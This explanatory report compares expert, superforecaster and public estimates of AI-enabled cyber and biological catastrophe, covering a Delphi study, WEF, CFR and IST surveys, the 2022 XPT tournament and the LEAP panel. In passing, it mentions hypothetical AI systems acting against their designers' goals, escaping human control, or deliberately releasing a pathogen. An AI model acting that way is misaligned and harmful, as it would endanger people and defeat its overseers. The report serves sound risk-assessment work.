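# Expert and forecaster estimates of AI-enabled cyber and biological catastrophe: what they found and how they compare

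## What is being estimated, and by what methods

Since 2022, researchers have asked scientists, security specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely it is that people will use AI to cause a cyber or biological catastrophe, and when. The answers are probabilities, dates and amounts of damage. Here, "AI-enabled" harm means harm that people cause deliberately with material help from an AI system. Some surveys count it together with "AI-caused" harm, where an AI system's own action or error is the main cause.

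An AI-enabled cyber catastrophe would be an attack on computer systems that causes national or global damage and that would have been harder to carry out, or less widespread, without AI. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter, describes a possible attack that closes hospitals, cuts power to cities and cripples government systems. Another form is a data-damaging worm, malicious software that spreads by itself between computers and encrypts, wipes or corrupts their data.

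An AI-enabled biological catastrophe would be a disease outbreak that someone starts deliberately, using knowledge or skill from an AI system. It might kill thousands of people, or millions if it spread worldwide. The main biological surveys cover a slightly broader category, human-caused epidemics, which includes accidental releases as well as deliberate attacks.

### Why governments and developers want the numbers

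Part of the demand for risk estimates comes from law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The code of practice under the EU AI Act requires developers to estimate and model systemic risk by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define this phrase and that specialists have not agreed on what it means.

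Developers face a related problem. Several have published safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them, but a test score does not show how much harm to expect. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the nonprofit research group GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), states that it is unclear how large a rise in cybercrime should trigger those safeguards. Official thresholds also differ widely. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, a hundred times the Californian figure.

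Ranking the two dangers matters because model testers have limited time and public money spent on vaccines cannot be spent on network defense. The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their effort accordingly. Timing also matters, because some defenses take years to build and a danger expected in 2028 leaves less time to build them than one expected in 2040.

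### Why past frequencies do not settle the matter

Analysts can estimate the risk of car accidents or house fires by counting past events and projecting the rate forward, but there have been almost no biological attacks to count. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm when one does. They argue that nobody can observe any of these for a sophisticated modern biological attack, because the base rate of successful ones is effectively zero. Analysts therefore have no series of outcomes they could use to correct a wrong estimate.

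Cyber forecasters have more data to start from, since intrusions happen often enough to yield statistics, as Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. But there is much less data on the most damaging attacks. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, and consider them plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever. Larger losses have no precedent. According to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, an attack on the US grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage, which is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack has caused so far. Even the cost of everyday cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from $500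 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion.

AI makes any existing record of attacks less useful for estimating future rates, because past attackers lacked the capability in question. Incident databases are also a poor guide to AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues note that the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part, and that attacks made without any AI will become hard to find for comparison. Laboratory tests of AI models are a better guide to whether a capability exists than to how often anyone will misuse it.

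Where historical data is scarce, researchers rely on expert judgment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends this approach and lists established procedures for collecting expert opinion. These procedures, known as structured expert elicitation, fix the definitions in advance, record the experts' reasons and set a rule for combining their answers. The use of expert judgment predates concern about AI, and its history gives some reason for caution. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) describes a 2005 survey in which experts gave even odds to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. He also cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

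Lohn's more basic objection is that a single probability combines randomness with ignorance, and he thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk. He gives the example of a six-sided die with three faces visible, one of them marked with a star. A reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the evidence guarantees only one starred face, and there could be as many as four. By his arithmetic, two experts can both answer 25% even though one has nearly all the relevant evidence and the other has almost none. He would still ask for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Few of the exercises that produced the estimates ask this, so their figures are best read as summaries of informed opinion.

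### Four kinds of exercise

In a rating panel, specialists score many AI risks on a common scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts judge 24 risks over a five-year horizon, on a severity scale whose top step meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The advantage of a panel is that the same people judge every risk in the same way. The drawback is that categories such as "weapons and cyberattacks" are too broad for anyone to later mark as having happened or not.

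General forecasting panels estimate whether an event will happen by a given date, or when it will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave of one such panel, in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven forecasting record) answered the same questions. One question concerned an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and another concerned a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such questions because their outcomes will eventually be known, so the forecasts can in principle be scored. Scoring depends on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event occurred, which can be strict. For example, the same panel forecast when a major government would restrict the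 initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

Studies of a single danger are narrower but more detailed. Their respondents are largely domain experts, such as virologists or security researchers, often joined by superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that language models had gained particular abilities. Researchers can ask for the overall risk directly, or ask for its parts (how many attackers are capable, how many are willing, how much damage follows)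 and calculate the overall risk from those. Halstead and Righetti did both. They argue that asking for the parts shows where people disagree, while asking directly lets respondents give an estimate even if they think the breakdown itself is wrong. Such studies are slow and expensive, so *Scalable Delphi* tests language models as substitutes for the human panelists.

Some estimates come from open platforms. On a site such as Metaculus, anyone with an account can post a probability and change it as news arrives. Righetti mentions bioterrorism questions on Metaculus going back to 2016. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Platforms update their estimates far more often than surveys do, but the organizers do not control who answers.

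### What the forecasts measure

A probability can't be interpreted without knowing the period it covers. If a disaster has the same chance *p* every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 9.6% over ten years and 22% over twenty-five. This conversion is unreliable for AI, because hardly anyone expects the yearly risk to stay constant. Forecasts for 2028 alone, for the next five years and for the period to 2050 therefore can't be compared directly.

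Baseline risk is the estimated risk without the further AI capability that a question is about. A conditional forecast assumes that something else is true, for example that AI has passed a given test, but does not predict that it will be. If the baseline is 0.2%, the risk given the new capability is 1%, and the capability has a 30% chance of arriving, the overall risk is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 0.44%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that conditional forecasts are more useful to decision makers than plain ones, because an official can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given policy would change it.

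Uplift is the difference AI makes beyond what existing tools allow. Its size depends on the baseline, and researchers choose different baselines. Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes the AI systems that existed when they wrote. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI, and OpenAI's policy on biological threats uses the tools available in 2021. Uplift in skill also differs from uplift in risk, because an attacker needs intent, materials and luck as well as skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a trial showing a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

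The severity threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage an event must cause to count. Raising it can only lower the probability, and the size of the drop depends on the type of danger.

Most exercises report the median, which is the middle answer when all answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five forecasters say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 1%, while the average is 6.7%. Halstead and Righetti cite research in which a group's pooled estimate is more accurate than those of its individual members. However, a reader who sees only the 1% median would not know that one forecaster said 30%.

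Expected annual harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes in a year, weighted by their probabilities. It makes dangers of different sizes comparable, but it can also make very different dangers look the same. In a hypothetical example, one risk has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. Both have an expected annual harm of $1 billion, although the first is 100 times as likely and the second would cause 100 times as much damage. The table also includes an assumed probability for each risk before AI.

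| | Common disaster | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Years until one is as likely as not to have happened | about 7 | about 693 |
| Damage if it happens | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected annual harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance in a year before AI | 8% | 0.02% |
| Rise in the yearly chance | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| Rise in expected annual harm | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

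### Five senses of "ranks first"

Someone who ranks cyber catastrophe above biological catastrophe, or the reverse, may mean that the one ranked first is more likely, that it will happen sooner, that it would be worse if it happened, that its expected harm is larger, or that AI increases its risk more.

In the table, the likelier event is also expected sooner only because the chances never change over time. A danger that depends on some future capability could have almost no chance of happening before 2035 and a high chance afterward, so it could be the likelier of two dangers by 2050 and still be expected later. For some timing questions, forecasters must also assume that the event will happen, so they can give an early date for an improbable disaster.

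Two risks with the same expected harm can also differ in severity. A government that could absorb a $10 billion loss every decade might never recover from a single $1 trillion loss, even if the average loss per year were the same. Comparing cyber with biology on expected harm also requires a common unit, because researchers usually count cyber damage in dollars and biological damage in deaths. Anterola and colleagues point to the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life as a way to convert deaths into dollars, but they prefer to leave biological harm in casualties because any conversion is contestable.

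The effect of AI can also be measured in more than one way. In the table, AI multiplies the chance of the rare disaster by five, but this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. It multiplies the chance of the common disaster by only 1.25, which adds two percentage points. A developer deciding whether to release a model has most reason to care about the added risk, in whatever unit it is measured, because the baseline risk would exist without the model.

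## Expert panels that rate many AI risks side by side

The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 gives experts' average probability of catastrophe for each of 24 AI risks. It puts cyber and biological catastrophe in one category, so it doesn't rank them separately. Several surveys of policy and security specialists list the two separately, but they mostly collect ratings of severity or concern, which are hard to turn into probabilities.

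### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues, an MIT-led team, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each had spent at least two years in a role related to AI risk or had produced at least three substantial pieces of research or policy work on it. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, they included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from banks and other large companies. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts.

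The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below. The others included harm to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms.

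| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | One city loses power |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power |
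| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power |

The experts filled in this scale twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies keep their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because a concrete figure, such as a share of GDP, might have steered the answers, so different experts may have pictured very different policies.

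### What the experts answered

These five risks have the highest average severity under business as usual. The percentages are averages, not medians, across the experts who rated each risk.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
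| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how much each average might have changed with a different sample of experts, but they don't measure how wrong the experts as a group might be. The intervals for "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap almost entirely, so the half-point gap between their averages is no reason to think one is more likely than the other.

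Pragmatic mitigations lowered the figure for weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points to 12%, level with the mitigated figure for environmental harm from AI. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the figures that started highest fell furthest: experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, they may know of measures already under way, or the figures may have had more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

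In a separate question, the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them for the same five years. The largest share, 26.8% of experts, chose weapons and cyberattacks, ahead of power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

### Why the study cannot rank cyber against biology

The category's full name is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It covers people who use AI to write malware or to develop weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and weapons that select targets on their own. An expert who thought a cyber catastrophe 20% likely and a biological one 1% likely would therefore give about the same answer as an expert who thought the reverse.

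The figure for dangerous capabilities does not help separate them. That category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident, or an AI system acting against its designers' goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Adding the 21.0% to the 21.5% would therefore count some events twice.

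The researchers took their categories from an MIT catalog that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks under 24 headings. They kept the headings broad to save the experts time. Besides the two severity scenarios, the panel judged how vulnerable seven kinds of organization or person and 14 economic sectors were to each risk. The researchers acknowledge that the "weapons and cyberattacks" category ranges from national programs for autonomous weapons to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool.

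The supplementary files include three to five of the experts' written comments on each risk. The researchers chose them partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. All five comments on weapons and cyberattacks deal mainly with cyberattacks, and only one mentions biology, in passing. Many raters may therefore have had cyberattacks in mind when they gave their 21%. But five comments are weak evidence, since 84 experts claimed expertise in the category.

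Comments about biology appear under other headings, and most are conditional. One expert named cyberweapons and chemical or biological threats as two separate top concerns, and described AI-automated hacking as already under way, but said only that AI "could potentially" help non-experts make existing biological or chemical weapons and help experts make new ones. Another saw massive risks from specialized biology models "if they advance". A third imagined a catastrophe with no attacker, in which an AI system running laboratory experiments to solve some human problem creates a virus that escapes and kills humanity. A fourth cited drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which are neither a cyber nor a biological threat, as harm from dangerous capabilities that had already happened. None of these experts put separate probabilities on cyber and biological catastrophe.

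### What the 21% measures

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, a news report on the study, presented the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm "that could kill millions". But the panel's scale also counted a $100 billion loss, or a worldwide collapse of privacy or democracy, as a catastrophe, even if no one died.

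The financial threshold matters most for cyberattacks, because ordinary losses from theft and extortion can add up to it. One expert argued that attacks using AI already exceed a catastrophic level of "$20b per year", apparently meaning $100 billion spread over five years. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, the central figure used by Anterola and colleagues, AI would have to account for only 4% of it to reach that total. An expert who instead pictured a single devastating attack was applying a much stricter test. Another panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the result would also qualify as catastrophic, even in a flourishing economy.

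Saeri and colleagues had already raised this threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. Six experts who tried out a draft of the survey objected that $10 billion was too low relative to the scale's other severity levels. Some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

The researchers also doubt that the top level means the same thing for every kind of harm. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They note that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters reaching the top level than slow social changes, which could raise weapons and cyberattacks in the ranking regardless of the actual danger. They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.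 They warn against combining the probabilities for different risks into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the risks are probably correlated.

The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. An expert with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly would have given 20% to the catastrophic level, which is close to the panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts did not all answer this way, because their average severity was 3.49 and an even spread would have produced 3.0. Still, some pull toward an even spread would help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

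The severity ratings are also hard to compare because different experts rated different risks. Everyone considered the full list when naming their top concerns, but experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. The researchers chose this approach because generalists could not easily tell 24 technical risks apart, but they recognize that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. The choice can change a ranking considerably. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks were also rated as a single category, and experts could rate it if they knew about any part of it, so a network security specialist with no background in biology would have given one figure covering both.

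Outside forecasts do little to settle whether 21% is reasonable. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose participants gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, while the panel's was one million. The respondents also differed, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The researchers also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support, because the question's death threshold is a thousandth of the panel's and an estimate as low as about 2% would still be within a factor of ten.

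### Surveys that list the dangers separately

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers global risks of every kind, with separate entries for cyber and biological dangers. More than 1,300 experts around the world rated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Separately, they picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026".

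| Entry | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years | Share choosing it as likeliest crisis of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 | 3% |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 | 1% |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 | 1% |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 | 4% |

Cyber insecurity ranks well above the entry for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards over both periods, although the gap shrinks from 22 places to 12. Respondents under 30 ranked that entry tenth over ten years, compared with twentieth for the whole group.

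This compares two loose categories. "Cyber insecurity" is a broad label for a problem that already exists, and the biological entry includes nuclear war. Neither mentions AI, which has its own entry. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked so low over the two-year horizon because respondents saw its harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. If so, cyber insecurity may include some of their worry about AI-enabled attacks.

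The phrase "likely impact" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the damage if the event happens or that damage weighted by its likelihood. For the two-year horizon, respondents ranked pollution ninth, 19 places above biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards. Few people would expect two years of pollution to do more damage than a nuclear war, so many respondents were probably allowing for likelihood. A low rank for the biological entry is therefore compatible with believing that such an event would be extremely destructive but very unlikely.

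The 3% for cyber insecurity is the share of respondents who thought it the most likely source of a global crisis, not the probability of a cyber crisis. If 100 people all believe that a trade war has a 50% chance of causing a crisis and a cyberattack has a 40% chance, all 100 will name the trade war and the cyberattack will score 0%.

A rating of concern has a similar problem. It does not show whether someone is worried about an attack because it seems likely, because it would be terrible, or because governments seem to be neglecting it. Such ratings do show which dangers a group would prioritize. If similar people answer the same question every year, the ratings can also show whether concern is rising. To get a probability, a researcher would need to define the event, the period and the threshold, and then ask for a number.

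*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy specialists to rate separately the likelihood and impact of 30 possible conflicts and crises in 2026. One was that a state or other group "undertakes a highly disruptive, artificial intelligence–enabled cyberattack on U.S. critical infrastructure". Respondents rated its likelihood as moderate, meaning an "even chance" of happening that year. They rated its impact as high, meaning it would directly threaten the United States, a treaty ally or a vital interest, and so would likely lead to an American military response. Together, these ratings put it in the top of three priority tiers.

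Read literally, that is a probability of about 50% within a single year, far above the Delphi panel's 21% over five years for a much broader category. There are good reasons to doubt that reading. Respondents rated 28 of the 30 events as moderately or highly likely, so by their own definitions they should have expected at least 14 of them in one year. The survey does not define "highly disruptive", which might cover anything from a regional hospital outage to a national blackout. Only about 620 of the roughly 15,000 people invited (4%) replied, and they specialized more in foreign policy than in computer security.

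None of the 30 events is a biological attack, but the list was set before the poll, so the omission doesn't show that respondents thought one unlikely. Stares and his colleagues collected suggestions on social media and narrowed them down with the Council's regional experts. They also exclude public health crises because they consider them too unpredictable to rate. Respondents could propose other dangers, but the published additions are all regional conflicts, such as fighting in the Arctic or the western Balkans.

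A survey of American national security professionals comes closer to the subject, since all its questions concern AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents placed adversaries' misuse of AI among their top three threats to national security. Biological and cyber weapons were both examples of such misuse, so this question has the same flaw as the Delphi category.

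Smaller groups then answered questions on their own fields. Of 42 cybersecurity experts, 57% expected AI to shift the balance toward attackers in the near term. Of 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 52% thought AI more helpful to offense in chemical and biological warfare, while 12% thought defense had the advantage. The second majority is only 13 people, and neither group judged the other's field. Among the weapons experts, 70% also expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapon development meaningfully within three years. This forecast gives the direction of the risk but not its size, and someone who expects a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand could agree with it.

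The Institute for Security and Technology did ask respondents for one probability of catastrophe, defined as AI causing at least 10 million deaths by 2050. It reports that 40% put the chance at 5% or more, so the median answer was below 5%, despite the high level of concern in the rest of the survey. The question covered every way AI might cause that many deaths, including the loss of human control over AI systems, so the answers cannot be separated into estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

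## Forecasting panels that cover many kinds of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters for probabilities of more precisely defined events, in a 2022 tournament and in a panel surveyed regularly since 2025. Tournament participants considered biological catastrophe less likely than catastrophe from AI, and were not asked about cyber catastrophe. In the panel's 2026 survey, forecasters considered cyberattacks one of the most likely causes of a much smaller disaster, ahead of deliberate weaponization of AI.

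### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialized in AI, biology or nuclear weapons, and others in catastrophic risk generally. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions, some covering the next few years and others running to 2100.

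Participants first forecast alone, then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers next combined the two groups in mixed teams. Finally, each team read forecasts and arguments from outside the team. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organizers gave prizes for good written arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much.

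Forecasters can easily be paid for accuracy on questions that settle within a year or two, but questions about 2100 settle too late for that. For dates after 2030, the organizers instead used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. For example, a participant who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance scores well if she correctly predicts that the median superforecaster will say 2%. The method rewards people for understanding what others think, and only indirectly for forecasting the catastrophe itself accurately.

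Hadshar, who analyzed the AI forecasts with the institute, cites evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. Nobody yet knows whether that holds over decades. The answer matters because the high scorers gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for AI experts as a whole. However, the superforecasters' advantage in scoring came from predicting one another's forecasts, and they may simply have known one another's opinions because they are a fairly small community.

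### What the participants forecast for AI and pathogens

In the tournament, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would not count, nor would a cyberattack that cost trillions of dollars and killed thousands.

The table gives median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100. The experts are AI specialists in the first row, biological risk specialists in the next two, and subject specialists of all kinds in the last.

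| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than AI or engineered pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of these three human-made dangers to cause one.

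Participants deliberated less over the biological estimates than over the AI estimates. The institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organizers kept the questions on biological catastrophe out of the main tournament. Participants answered them in surveys before and after it, without discussion or written reasons. The 3% median came from the second survey, which only seven biological risk experts completed, so one or two different answers could have changed it noticeably.

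The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. These figures come from a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The ranking also depends on what counts under each category, because AI is a technology, engineered pathogens are a type of disaster, and one catastrophe can involve both. Participants listed bioweapons among the ways an advanced AI system might kill people on this scale, so some may have counted an AI-made pandemic under AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, the outbreak would count under engineered pathogens. The organizers did not ask how much of the engineered-pathogen risk involved AI, so their results give no figure for AI-enabled biological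 catastrophe.

The main tournament included a less extreme biological question, on whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave this a 4% chance of happening by 2100, and the median biological risk expert gave it 10.25%.

Participants also forecast the number of smaller attacks by 2050. The biological risk experts expected 3.4 bioweapon attacks that killed more than 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected two. For attacks that killed more than 100,000, the median expert answered zero, while the superforecasters' medians for states and other attackers add up to about 0.19.

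An answer of zero is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen kills 80 million people. Accidental releases and the fifty extra years to 2100 could explain part of the difference. Some experts may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero for any rare event, instead of the expected number, which the question asked for. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. She also suggests that the experts may have had in mind a route that no question covered, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

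The written arguments about attacks dealt mostly with motive and difficulty. Most forecasters began from the historical record, in which no suspected bioweapon attack has killed 100,000 people. Many doubted that a government or terrorist group would choose a weapon it could not aim when it had easier ways to kill. But most teams expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought it would be easier to create a pathogen than to defend against it.

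The tournament had no separate category for cyber catastrophe. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruitment notice, named AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects. A cyberattack could count only under AI, if forecasters blamed AI for it, or in the total for any cause. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural disasters add up to about 8%, and their median for any cause was 9%. That leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including climate change, although medians do not add up exactly. Superforecasters evidently did not see cyberattacks as a major potential cause of 800 million deaths.

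When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded. They also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%), which may have mattered more to them than the chance of a catastrophe. After the tournament, superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, and they gave nuclear risk the largest share and AI the second largest.

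### A panel that answers again and again

The 2022 forecasts are out of date as a guide to current opinion, partly because participants underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same people repeatedly over three years. Sarma and colleagues think this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

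The project's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The experts' answers vary widely. About half of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median is therefore the middle of a wide spread, and few experts may hold that exact view.

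The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an early result after outside criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The error arose from the wording of the question, which involved predicting other people's judgments rather than giving one's own probability for an event.

Wave 9, the survey on major risks, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Other recent waves covered AI timelines, AI research and development, security and geopolitics, the economy, and robotics. The institute planned to ask about the benefits of AI in the next wave.

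### A serious AI accident or attack by 2050

One Wave 9 question asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other than in 2022. The question covers accidents as well as attacks, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than $100 billion in damage.

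The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters to assume that such an event happens and estimate when. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's 2050 estimate, used here as the chance that the event happens at all, gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

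A steady risk of 4% a year would produce nearly the same results, with the cumulative risk reaching 31% by the end of 2035 and 62% by the end of 2050. The forecasters' medians show no sharp rise in any particular period, though many forecasters may expect the danger to grow as AI improves.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues reported a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, which looks high next to these figures. The forecasting panel's experts gave a lower chance, about 16% by 2031, to an event that needs only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause. Part of the gap probably arises because Delphi raters could add up losses from five years of ordinary cybercrime, while the forecasting panel's question requires an event. The Delphi figure is also an average, not a median.

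### Which causes the forecasters expect

The institute's summary of Wave 9 lists the causes that forecasters most commonly expected, in order but without percentages.

| Position | Expected cause of the event |
|---|---|
| Highest | Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure; cyberattacks |
| Next | Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems |
| Lower | Transport accidents; deliberate human weaponization of AI |

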